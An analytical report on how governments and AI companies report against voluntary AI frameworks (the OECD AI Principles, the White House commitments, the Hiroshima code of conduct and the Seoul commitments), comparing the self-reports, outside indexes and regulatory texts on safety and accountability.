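# Which commitments governments and AI companies report, and which they skip, under voluntary AI frameworks

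## What the frameworks ask for and how actors report on them

Voluntary AI frameworks are published sets of principles or commitments on artificial intelligence that governments and companies may adopt but have no legal duty to. Much of international AI policy since 2019 has taken this form. Typically, a group of governments writes the text, and a government or company endorses it and later describes what it has done. This description is called a self-attestation, which is an actor's own statement that it meets a commitment, published without anyone else having checked it.

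Each framework is a set of items (principles, questions or commitments) that an actor can answer separately. Since no law compels an answer, an actor can report at length on some items and skip others. The common view that actors skip safety and accountability most often is hard to test, because the duties attached to each term differ between frameworks and because a percentage of skipped items means little unless the reader knows which actors it covers.

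### Four frameworks, 2019 to 2024

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 member countries, wrote the earliest of the main frameworks. Its Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), commonly called the OECD AI Principles, on 22 May 2019, after more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions and universities had worked on the principles. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20 drew its own AI principles from it a month later. The text sets out five values-based principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments alone, on research funding,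 data and computing infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation.

Any government may join the OECD recommendation as an adherent. By December 2023, eight countries outside the OECD had joined, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. In May 2024, the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union. The recommendation has no legal force, but there is a political expectation that adherents will do their best to follow it.

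Governments report to the OECD itself. According to its review of the first five years (OECD, 2024), the OECD invites a national contact point in each jurisdiction twice a year to fill in a structured survey of AI policies, with fields for the type of instrument, the budget and the target group. The entries go into a public database, which held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in January 2024. Because governments report by policy rather than by principle, a government that has done nothing about safety lists no safety policy and has no blank field to explain.

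An OECD committee reports to the Council on the progress of adherents as a group, with the next report due within five years of the 2024 revision. The Recommendation does not provide for inspecting individual governments' entries. The OECD has also published an index that compares countries, but it is built around the five recommendations to governments, so it is of little use for comparing countries on the safety and accountability principles.

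The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments for companies. The Biden administration announced in July 2023 that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted them. Eight more firms, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple signed in July 2024. The document has no application procedure; the administration recruited the signatories and announced them in groups.

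In the July text, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose models trailed the leaders could have signed that version and had very few obligations for any model it released. For the companies that signed in September, the administration changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

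Companies promised to publish a report with each significant new model in scope. They did not promise a periodic account of how they were meeting all eight commitments, and no office receives one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a design flaw because the promises were public, yet nobody created a mechanism to monitor them or tell the public about progress. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

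On 30 October, the European Commission (2023) published the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It lists 11 actions, from testing for risks before release to protecting personal data and intellectual property. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may endorse it. The G7 promised monitoring tools in the code but did not include any. In 2024 it asked the OECD to build one, and the resulting questionnaire opened in February 2025.

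Under the first version of the OECD's rules, an organisation can file a report only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD Recommendation. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires the organisation to answer every question, renew its report each year and attest that the contents are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is eligible, that every question has an answer and that the links open, but they do not assess the substance. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate information, but the evidence would presumably have to come from someone other than its staff.

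The most recent of the four frameworks is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies accepted at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) emphasised the geographical spread of the companies, which included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies had joined by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

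Each company that signed the Seoul text agreed to publish a safety framework, which is its policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Companies also agreed to share more detailed information with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, where appropriate. The text names no body to collect or judge the frameworks. Signatories are expected to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks.

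Of the four frameworks, only the Hiroshima code has a standard reporting form for companies, and the only routine check is that companies have filled it in completely.

### Safety and accountability in each text

"Safety" covers different work in different frameworks, and the meaning of "accountability" varies even more.

| Framework | What it asks under safety | What it asks under accountability |
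|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (text since 2024) | Systems that pose no unreasonable safety or security risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or adverse conditions; means to override, repair or retire a system that causes undue harm; protection of information integrity where feasible | Answering for proper functioning and for respect of the other principles; traceable data, processes and decisions; risk management in every phase; responsible business conduct |
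| White House commitments | Internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave); sharing information on risks with companies and governments | No such heading; public reporting on models, under "trust", comes closest |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | No single safety chapter; testing before release, including independent external testing, and monitoring for misuse and incidents afterwards | No single accountability chapter; public reports on each significant release; published governance and risk management policies |
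| Seoul commitments | Assessing severe risks; setting thresholds for intolerable risk; not developing or deploying a model if safeguards cannot keep it below them | Adhering to the risk commitments; internal governance, with assigned roles and enough resources |

The frameworks differ on outside testing. The White House text makes it a safety duty, and the Hiroshima code makes it part of risk evaluation. The Seoul commitments include it among the current best practices that signatories affirm, and again as something risk assessments should consider "as appropriate". The OECD's principles on safety and accountability do not mention it, so a government could have many policies under the OECD's safety principle without any of them requiring independent testing.

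Accountability also means different things in different frameworks. In the Seoul commitments, it mostly means assigning roles within the company, while openness towards outsiders comes under a separate heading, transparency. The Hiroshima code links accountability to public reporting. The OECD's version is the broadest because it makes actors answerable for all the other principles. A company that appoints a risk officer and publishes nothing partly meets the Seoul commitment on accountability but does almost nothing to meet the Hiroshima one.

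The boundary between safety and accountability has also moved within a single framework, the OECD Principles. In the 2019 text, the safety principle had one paragraph each on safe functioning, traceability (keeping records of data and decisions so that others can analyse what a system did) and systematic risk management, while the accountability principle was a single sentence. The revision of 3 May 2024 moved traceability and risk management from safety to accountability because, according to the five-year review, both apply across all the values-based principles and every phase of a system's life. The revision also added information integrity and the duty to be able to override or shut down a harmful system to the safety principle. The override duty was prompted by discussion of losing control over AI at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

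The new wording is sensible, but it complicates counting. The same review, written against the old text, gives three kinds of examples of governments acting on safety: algorithmic impact assessments, such as the one Canada requires of federal institutions before they automate administrative decisions; records of data for traceability, such as Türkiye's planned National Data Dictionary; and laws on self-driving cars. Under the new wording, the impact assessments and data records fit better under accountability, and only the driving laws clearly remain under safety. A count by principle that spans May 2024 could therefore show safety falling and accountability rising even if no government had changed a policy. Comparisons over time need to apply one version of the text throughout or treat the two principles together.

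### Six ways to avoid an item

Wang and colleagues observe that a company facing a voluntary measure can decline to take part, claim to take part without acting, act only in part, or act in a way that outsiders cannot verify. Tracing one commitment from the invitation to the years after signing reveals a few more possibilities. Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, develops large language models, and the commitment is to have independent experts test each major model before release.

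1. Larkfield does not join. Its name is missing from the list of signatories, and there is no document in which to look for an answer.
2. Larkfield joins and files nothing. It appears in the press release beside its competitors, and nobody outside learns whether any expert has seen the model.
3. Larkfield files a report but leaves the question on outside testing blank, or writes "not applicable".
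4. Larkfield answers in general terms: it takes testing very seriously and works with a wide range of partners. The answer names no tester, no model and no date.
5. Larkfield states that independent experts tested the model before release. None did.
6. Larkfield has its first model tested, reports this truthfully, and drops the promise before the second model, either by leaving the framework or by rewriting its own policy.

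A "skipped item" is one that a company leaves blank, marks "not applicable" or answers without saying what it does. Readers can find only these forms of avoidance in the reports themselves. Companies that never joined or never filed have no report to check, and a false claim looks like a strong answer. A study that relies only on self-reports will therefore score Larkfield higher if it lies about an item than if it leaves the item blank.

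A company can have a legitimate reason to skip an item. If Larkfield only built products on other firms' models, "not applicable" might be a fair answer to some questions. Wang and colleagues similarly criticize the White House commitments for asking even companies that largely do not develop models to protect model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model). It can also be unclear whether a company has met an item. If Larkfield pays two chemists to try the model for an afternoon, whether it can truthfully report that "independent experts tested the model" depends on how much testing the item requires. The White House text calls for a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" testing regime but sets no minimum.

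A framework's rules make some of these routes easier than others. The Hiroshima questionnaire does not accept blanks, so respondents may well give more general answers instead. The Seoul commitments ask how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing a company's models, so a company could answer in full by writing that none are. They also let companies change their approach later if they publish the change and their reasons, so a company can partly retreat without breaking the pledge. The White House commitments set no deadline, so a company can say nothing about most items without missing one.

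A real case on the same item shows how hard it can be to place a company on the list. At the November 2023 summit, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Nobody could have told from the pledge whether the three were avoiding the commitment or only delayed, because it set no date, a weakness it shares with any undated promise.

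### Who is in the denominator

Much of the disagreement about how often companies skip an item comes from which companies are counted in the denominator. Suppose that 40 companies could join a framework, 20 sign it, and 10 of those file a report. Eight of the 10 describe their outside testing, and two skip the question.

Of the 10 companies that filed reports, 2 (20%) did not account for their testing. Among all 20 signatories, the figure is 12 (60%), because the 10 that filed nothing have not accounted for their testing either. Among all 40 eligible companies, it is 32 (80%). The first figure measures what companies leave out once they have decided to report, the second how many signatories have not accounted for their promise, and the third how much of the industry has given no account of its testing. Strictly, only the first is a rate of skipped items, because the other two include companies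 that filed no report. None of the figures measures how many companies do no testing, since a company that reports nothing may still test and a company that claims to test may not.

The choice between counting only filers and counting all eligible companies also affects which items look neglected. If six of the ten filers skip a second question, on the security of model weights, then filers leave it unanswered three times as often as the question on outside testing (60% against 20%). Among all eligible companies, including the 30 that filed nothing, the figures are 90% and 80%. The difference is four companies in both cases, but four is a much smaller share of 40 than of ten. The claim that actors skip safety most can therefore have strong support among filers and very little among all eligible companies.

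Withdrawals can improve the published record without any increase in outside testing. If the two companies that skipped the testing question leave the framework, and the analyst drops them from the count, the skip rate among filers falls from 20% to zero. Any comparison between years should therefore follow the same companies, or at least list those that left.

For real frameworks, the widest denominator, everyone who could take part, is often a guess. The governments that might adhere to the OECD Principles can be counted, but nobody has a list of every organisation that could file under the Hiroshima code, particularly now that, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it is open to firms that only deploy AI systems as well as those that develop them. The middle category, organisations that have pledged to report, can also produce a misleading rate. When it launched the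 second version of the questionnaire in May 2026, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it. By the end of November, the OECD's public list held 35 reports for 2026, but only about 20 came from organisations on the May list. The return among those that had pledged was therefore nearer two fifths than the two thirds suggested by the total. Mistral AI and Capgemini had pledged but not yet filed, while Anthropic and Hitachi had filed without appearing among the pledges. Filing is open all year, so some of the missing reports may just be late.

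## What governments report to the OECD and what they leave out

Governments report to the OECD policy by policy, not principle by principle, so there are few blank answers to count. To find out what governments leave out, researchers have to look at the mix of policies they submit and compare it with what others find.

### The OECD.AI database

The OECD publishes the submissions in a database on OECD.AI, a website it set up in February 2020. It has since rebuilt the database as the OECD.AI Policy Navigator. According to the OECD's announcement, *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, it covers over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, up from 1,020 in January 2024. The OECD plans a simpler form that would let national contact points add new initiatives directly.

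According to the Navigator's entry on itself, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), both contact points and OECD analysts submit content. A contact point added this entry in July 2025, and an analyst updated it in December. The database is therefore only partly self-reported. If an analyst adds a law that a government never mentioned, it still appears under that government's name, and readers could easily assume the government chose to report it. Each entry records who added it, so anyone studying selective reporting should first separate the entries added by contact points from those added by analysts.

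The OECD groups initiatives by principle, but neither the announcement nor the sample entry explains whether contact points or analysts choose the principle for each one. Initiatives often fit more than one. An algorithmic impact assessment, for example, could plausibly go under fairness, transparency, safety or accountability, and an official who wants to show activity on safety has a reason to list it under safety.

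The OECD's 2024 review of the Recommendation gave totals for four of the ten principles as of January 2024. Adherents had reported 400 initiatives on the digital ecosystem for AI (mainly data and computing infrastructure), about 290 on research and development, and over 200 on skills and the labour market. The database also held more than 300 on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.

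Some initiatives must count towards more than one principle, because adherents had reported 850 initiatives in total, and the figures for the digital ecosystem, research and skills alone add up to about 890. A national strategy that covers all ten principles could count towards each of them. The totals therefore cannot show what share of government effort goes to each principle.

The review gives examples but no totals for the principles on human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The published counts therefore do not show whether governments report least on safety and accountability.

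### Aaronson's audit of 2022

An earlier paper, *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI* (Aaronson, 2022), examined each entry that 61 countries and the European Union had posted by the summer of 2022. Aaronson, of George Washington University, and a research assistant sorted the entries into categories they devised and compared the entries with national websites.

The 62 governments had posted 814 entries. Thirty had no content and four were duplicates, which left 780. The 30 blank entries are the closest thing in the database to skipped items in the strict sense, and at under 4% they are a minor problem. The kinds of policy that governments chose to list are more informative:

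- 174 strategies
- 134 grants and other publicly funded programmes
- 82 new government bodies
- 79 platforms and infrastructure projects
- 73 sets of principles or guidance
- 56 laws and regulations

Plans and spending made up the largest share of the 780 entries. Most of the rest were miscellaneous measures, reports and advisory bodies. Laws and regulations made up only 7% of the total.

A few governments also accounted for much of the reporting. The EU had 58 entries, the United States 55 and the United Kingdom 50, and the ten most active reporters together made up 47% of the total. Generalizations about what governments report to the OECD are therefore based largely on those ten.

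Governments described 48 of their initiatives as evaluated, but Aaronson found four evaluations with a clear method. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, later published a revised version of the study, and its *Executive Summary* breaks down the other 44. Twenty-seven had no link to an evaluation, eight linked to reports that described a programme without assessing whether it had met its objectives, three linked to error pages, two linked to government websites with no evaluation, and one linked to a document Aaronson could not translate. The remaining three were labelled evaluations but had no methodology.

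Some of the 27 missing links may be clerical oversights, and a ministry may well have an evaluation that was not linked. But a reader who trusted the label would have counted 12 times as many evaluations as could be verified.

Even the four successes provide little evidence about AI policy. They covered Canada's national AI strategy, a Canadian genomics funding body, Denmark's general innovation fund, and Norway's data protection authority. Only the evaluation of Canada's AI strategy assessed an AI programme as such, and CIFAR, the institute that received the federal money for that strategy, carried it out with the consultancy Accenture. The Norwegian evaluation dates from 2011, eight years before the OECD Principles existed. Aaronson considered all four useful and credible but none completely independent.

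OECD staff who read an early draft objected that governments had launched most of the initiatives in 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them effectively. They also said they encourage governments to evaluate their own programmes and to think about what data they will need. Aaronson replied that some of the programmes had started decades earlier, and that governments had had years to work out how to assess them.

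The reply is weaker than it looks, because the oldest entries are a poor guide to how soon anyone can evaluate an AI policy. They include an Italian supercomputing centre, whose parent consortium dates from 1969, and a Belgian nanoelectronics centre from 1984, which governments had adapted or relabelled as AI initiatives. Canada's strategy, which began in 2017 and had an evaluation by 2020, is a better guide. On that timetable, governments could have produced at least preliminary evaluations of their 2019 programmes by the time of the audit, but almost none had.

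Aaronson also searched the titles for words such as "trustworthy", "responsible", "inclusive" and "ethical", and found them in 41 entries, or 5%. This is only a rough count. The list counts one Maltese framework twice because its title contains both "trustworthy" and "ethical". It also includes Lithuania's bioethics committee, which has at best an indirect connection with AI, and Colombian guidelines on data trusts, which are arrangements for sharing data. It leaves out Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, one of the strictest sets of rules on government use of AI, because the title contains none of the words.

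Aaronson acknowledges the problem in the findings chapter of the revised version, posted online as *Table 1*. The OECD counted 170 initiatives under its values-based principles, which would be about 22% of the 780 usable entries. That count is probably too high, because it includes anything a government reported under that theme. The true share of initiatives meant to make AI trustworthy is most likely between 5% and 22%. The 5% figure on its own mainly reflects how the entries are worded, but promotion and capacity-building are well ahead at either figure.

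The audit also shows that a missing entry is weak evidence of inaction. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade agreement with provisions on AI, in 2020. All three governments reported to the database, but only Chile listed the agreement. Similarly, UNESCO's member states collectively adopted its agreement on AI ethics, but only Argentina and Egypt listed their part in the work on it.

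To explain the omissions, OECD staff said that contact points may not have complete information from all the agencies working on AI, and that some report everything they know of while others report less. Aaronson also found some entries, including public consultations, for which national websites showed no sign that the government had done what it reported.

### The OECD's own review

The OECD's 2024 review used a larger database but mostly the same kind of evidence. By January 2024, 41 adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one. The OECD compared the strategies with its Principles and found that most strategies focused on inclusive growth and sustainable development, human-centred values and fairness, research and development, and building human capacity. Research funding and skills were among the top priorities. Most strategies and ethics guidelines also listed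 transparency as a property of trustworthy AI, although the OECD described it as complex to put into practice.

The review is a useful catalogue of what governments are trying, but a weak assessment. It finds that the evidence "indicates progress" on every values-based principle, so readers cannot tell whether governments neglect safety more than fairness. It also does not grade individual governments. The OECD wrote the review for its own members and based it largely on what they had submitted, so much criticism would be surprising.

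The OECD was more candid in the detail, where it said that measures to promote human rights and human-centred values were mostly non-binding guidelines. It said efforts to monitor AI's effects on the labour market appeared limited, and called for more work there. It described mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating national strategies as "still rare", though it expected them to spread as the strategies matured. This was nearly two years after OECD staff had told Aaronson that evaluation might be premature, and programmes launched in 2019 were by then more than four years old.

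For the same review, the OECD sent government delegates a questionnaire in December 2023. It asked about the Principles and about what delegates saw as the main opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The review presents their answers on opportunities and risks in charts. These answers are opinions, so a government that names disinformation as a top risk may or may not have a policy on it. A government missing from a chart may have no view, or may not have answered. A difference between the number of respondents on opportunities and the number on risks doesn't show that governments are hiding anything about risk. Showing that would require the individual replies and the reasons for the missing ones.

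### An outside count of 135 countries

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because it did not rely on governments to submit information or agree to be included. It assessed 135 countries and territories for the period from November 2023 to September 2025. A researcher in each country searched for public evidence and filled in a detailed survey, and a separate team reviewed the answers. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa published the Index, with funding mainly from Canadian and British public bodies.

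For each of the Index's 17 policy topics, the researchers asked whether the national government has adopted a framework, meaning a law, regulation, strategy, policy or guideline that addresses the topic. Drafts do not count. They also asked whether there is at least one government-led initiative on the topic, such as a training programme, a public register, an audit or a new oversight body. An initiative can implement a framework or exist without one.

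The Index also scores each country out of 100, with a global average of about 35. The coverage figures for each topic are a better guide to which items governments act on, because 30% of the score reflects background conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity, and another 10% reflects civil society activity.

| Topic | Countries with a framework | Countries with a government-led initiative | Framework coverage outside Europe |
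|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 71 (53%) | 86 (64%) | 45% |
| Transparency and explainability | 78 (58%) | 38 (28%) | 48% |
| Safety and security | 69 (51%) | 48 (36%) | 41% |
| Access to redress and remedy | 58 (43%) | 33 (24%) | 32% |
| Labour protections | 39 (29%) | 30 (22%) | 14% |
| Public disclosure of government algorithmic systems | 24 (18%) | 22 (16%) | 14% |
| Average of all 17 topics | 42% | 33% | 33% |

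The first two columns of figures come from Adams and colleagues, with some country counts calculated from their percentages. The last column is derived from their regional figures.

AI literacy is the only topic in the table on which more countries have an initiative than a framework. A government can run a course without passing a law, few people object to it, and the result looks good in a report. More countries have a framework on transparency than on any other topic in the Index, but fewer than half as many have an initiative on it.

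Governments address safety more than is commonly assumed. Coverage is above average for frameworks and slightly above average for initiatives, and about 30 countries have gained a safety framework since the first edition of the Index in 2024. But these texts often define safety narrowly, as technical reliability and protection against system failure. Only 49 countries (36%) have a framework on AI-enabled misinformation and violence.

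The evidence on accountability is mixed. Over two fifths of countries have a framework on redress (ways for people to challenge an AI-related decision and obtain a remedy), but only a quarter have an initiative on it. The table has no row for oversight bodies because the Index counts them as a form of implementation. Among countries with an active framework, the researchers found independent oversight bodies in only 28 (29 in another passage of the same publication), while 70 had implemented a framework through training courses or workshops. Only 22 had a monitoring and evaluation system, consistent with the OECD's remark that these are rare.

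#### What the 55% implementation rate measures

The best-known figure in the Index is that governments show evidence of implementing their frameworks in only 55% of cases. A case is one country and one topic, so 135 countries and 17 topics make 2,295 possible cases. The country has a framework in about 960 of them (42%). The researchers found at least one government-led action on the same topic in 55% of those 960. The rate was 66% in the Global North and 45% in the Global South, the Index's terms for developed and developing economies.

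The 55% is the share of frameworks with any visible follow-up, not the share of promises that governments have kept. A single workshop on transparency is enough to count a transparency framework as implemented, so the figure includes a good deal of activity that would protect nobody. It may also miss rules that some governments enforce without publicising it, because the researchers could only find what was public. The figure is not comparable with Aaronson's four evaluations out of 48, which count programmes that were evaluated, not just carried out.

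EU law also complicates the comparison. For ten of the topics, including transparency, safety, redress and labour protections, the researchers counted the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act as binding frameworks in every EU member state they assessed, but they looked for implementation only at the national level. An EU country can therefore count as having a framework on redress that its own government didn't write, and then count as failing to implement it. For these countries, the implementation rate partly measures how quickly national authorities have followed up on EU law.

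Disclosure of government systems is not among the ten topics. Some of the gap between disclosure (18%) and redress (43%) therefore comes from EU legislation, which is why the table includes a column for the 103 countries outside Europe. The topics rank in much the same order there, but the gaps between them change. Redress falls to 32%. Labour protections fall to 14%, the same as disclosure, and these two topics have the lowest framework coverage of all 17 outside Europe. The finding that governments rarely require themselves to disclose their own systems does not depend on how the Index treats the EU, but the higher overall figure for labour protections largely does.

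The Index cannot show that a particular government concealed or exaggerated a policy, because it did not check the entries in the OECD database and its 135 countries are a different group from the OECD's adherents or reporters. But its picture of public policy does not depend on what a contact point chooses to report, and it also shows that courses are common and independent oversight is rare.

### Accountability in the rules for AI

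Governments' draft laws and regulations suggest more interest in accountability than their databases and strategies do. *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) analyses 11 AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions: the United States, China, the European Union, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and Argentina. Fritz and Giardini work for Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. Their team tagged every provision using a list of over 70 regulatory requirements and assigned each requirement to one of the OECD's five values-based principles.

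Accountability made up a significant share of the requirements in every jurisdiction and was more prominent overall than fairness or safety. Its share was over 40% in the EU AI Act and over 30% in the American texts. Safety made up about 20% across jurisdictions. Fairness was most prominent in China, at over 30%, and transparency was most prominent outside the three largest powers, at over 25%. Inclusive growth had the smallest share, with a high of slightly over 10% in the United States.

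The priorities in the rulebooks are close to the reverse of those governments emphasise in their strategies and self-reports. Inclusive growth is one of the most common themes in national strategies and had more than 300 initiatives in the OECD's database, but it barely features in the rulebooks. Accountability is the largest category of requirement in the rulebooks, though the OECD's review gives no total for initiatives on it.

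The 40% figure depends partly on definitions. Fritz and Giardini updated their analysis in June 2024 to match the revised OECD Principles. The AI Act's many duties on risk management, documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems therefore presumably count as accountability, though some would have counted as safety under the 2019 wording. The two principles together make up roughly 60% of the Act's requirements, so under either wording, the claim that governments skip safety and accountability does not hold for this law.

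The seven jurisdictions in the sample are hardly typical, since all have drafted comprehensive rules on AI, and a government with no interest in holding anyone accountable would be less likely to do so. Some of the best-known proposals, including those in Canada and Brazil, had not become law at the time of the analysis. Counting requirements also gives a minor record-keeping duty the same weight as a ban.

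Strict accountability rules are concentrated in a few places. Adams and colleagues find that where countries in the Global South have a framework on one of the 17 topics, it is non-binding in 78% of cases, compared with 42% in the Global North. The AI Act and related EU rules account for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceability between the two editions of the Index.

### Why the self-reports look different from the laws

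Much of the contrast comes from what each source counts. In the OECD's database, a comprehensive AI law can appear as a single initiative, however many duties it contains. A scholarship scheme can also count as one, though Australia's doctoral scholarships in AI appeared as two in 2022. A government that passed one demanding law and set up ten research grants would therefore look about ten times as interested in research as in accountability. Fritz and Giardini's method has the opposite bias, because it counts every requirement in a law and ignores spending.

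The reporting form probably adds to the effect. A grant programme fits the OECD survey's fields for budget and target group, but a duty on companies to keep records has no obvious budget, and a busy official may not see it as something to report. Governments also have more political incentive to report a new research institute, which almost everyone welcomes, than a liability rule, which has opponents. It is hard to say how much each factor contributes, but comparing the entries that contact points added with those that OECD analysts added would help, because the analysts have no reason to promote any particular government.

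Governments say little about their own use of AI. The OECD's accountability principle applies to everyone who builds or operates an AI system, including a welfare agency that uses an algorithm to select claims for investigation. In practice, governments mostly treat the principle as something to require of others. This is clearest in transparency, where 78 of the 135 countries in the Index have a framework on transparency in AI, but only 24 have one that requires the state to disclose its own algorithmic systems. Public procurement, through which governments acquire many of these systems, has the second-lowest coverage, at 26%.

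Some governments have chosen to be open about their own use of algorithms. Canada requires federal departments to publish their algorithmic impact assessments and has set up a public register of government AI systems. The Netherlands has a national algorithm register. Colombia issued a binding directive in September 2025 that requires state bodies to publish the purpose of each algorithmic system, the data it uses and who developed it. The OECD's review adds a 2016 French law on the transparency of government algorithms and a British standard for recording their use. Governments report measures like these to the OECD when they have them, so the low numbers probably reflect a lack of policy more than a failure to report it.

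Governments are least likely to report AI systems they would rather not defend. Adams and colleagues looked for these separately and found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, the rule of law or democracy. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public spaces. Contact points have no obvious reason to submit such systems as policy initiatives, and the OECD does not ask about them in its survey, which covers policies.

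However, the list of 35 includes Canada and the Netherlands, two of the countries that the Index praises for disclosure. The researchers acknowledge that greater openness may make misuse easier to detect, and that abuses may go unreported where civil society is weak or information is hard to obtain. Disclosing government systems earns a country at most 4 points out of 100. Documented misuse in two categories would take about as many points from a country that would otherwise score 60. A government that publishes a full register therefore risks losing as many points as it gains, while one that keeps its systems secret avoids the penalty unless someone else uncovers them.

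## Company reports under the Hiroshima code of conduct

Unlike governments, companies that reported under the Hiroshima code of conduct in 2025 all filled in the same questionnaire, so readers can compare their answers to each question.

### The questionnaire

The OECD tested a draft of the questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries before the questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The final version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections.

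| Section | Questions | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Testing before release; use of outside experts |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | Protecting model weights, privacy and copyright |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Publishing what a model can and cannot do |
| Governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | Who oversees risk; how the organisation shares incidents |
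| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | Joint research on safety |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Education; the UN's development goals |

Most of the form covers safety and accountability. The sections on identifying risks, managing them and governing the organisation contain 24 of the 39 questions, so a company that avoided both subjects would leave more than half the form without real answers.

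No question in the Hiroshima reporting framework asks at what level of risk a company would stop developing a model or refuse to release it. The opening question comes closest, asking how the organisation defines and classifies risks, including "unreasonable" ones. Companies that describe a risk threshold in their reports therefore do so without being asked.

Only one question in the reporting questionnaire, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, has a yes-or-no answer. The rest are open-ended, with no page limit, and many combine several questions. One question, for example, covers risk metrics and their caveats, who can report incidents, and rewards for people who disclose vulnerabilities. A company can answer only the part about metrics and still pass the OECD's check that every question has an answer.

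The OECD publishes each report in full and without edits. For example, the first answer in Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains the same paragraph twice.

Under the rules, the OECD could later ask an organisation for supporting information, which it would not publish. Its grounds for removing an organisation from the public list include inaccuracy, going more than a year without a new report, and acting inconsistently with the submission. The last ground is the strongest because it covers what a company does as well as what it writes, but removal from a web page is a mild penalty.

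### Who filed in 2025

The first reports were due by 15 April 2025. Soon afterwards, the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* named 19 organisations that had filed reports. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, seven large Japanese technology and telecoms firms, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, and a Korean preparatory school.

Studies of this round count different numbers of reports because reports kept arriving. TELUS Digital of Canada brought the total to 20 in May. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and Abeja followed in October and November, and Infosys of India brought it to 25 on 29 December. The OECD now says its 2025 analysis covered all 25, but it published that analysis in September, when there were only 20.

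Thirteen developers had committed to taking part when the framework opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve had a report online by 23 April. The thirteenth, Amazon, published its report on 31 October, more than six months after the deadline.

Several large developers did not file reports in 2025. Meta and xAI (United States), Mistral AI (France) and Cohere (Canada) were eligible because of where they are based, but did not file. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu were ineligible because companies based in China could not file, so their absence does not show whether they were willing to report.

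Unfamiliarity with the form cannot explain every absence. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to design the framework had filed a report. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

### What the reports contain

Three groups of researchers have studied the first round of reports. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) summarised for the OECD what the first 20 reports described under each of the seven headings. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants, including four American firms, and then held a consultation meeting. These two studies relied on organisations that had chosen to report.

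Bogen and colleagues, who work mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, used a wider range of sources. They reviewed 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed company staff, civil society representatives and people who had helped design the framework. The survey drew 110 responses, and researchers were the largest group of respondents. The team also sought out organisations that knew of the framework but had not filed a report. None of the three studies checked whether companies did what they reported.

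#### Length, links and "not applicable"

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. An annex by Bogen and colleagues lists 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI, 28 for Google, 23 for Amazon and 10 for Anthropic. The Korean school's report was 14 pages. Length is a poor guide to substance. The second-longest report, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which marked multiple sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

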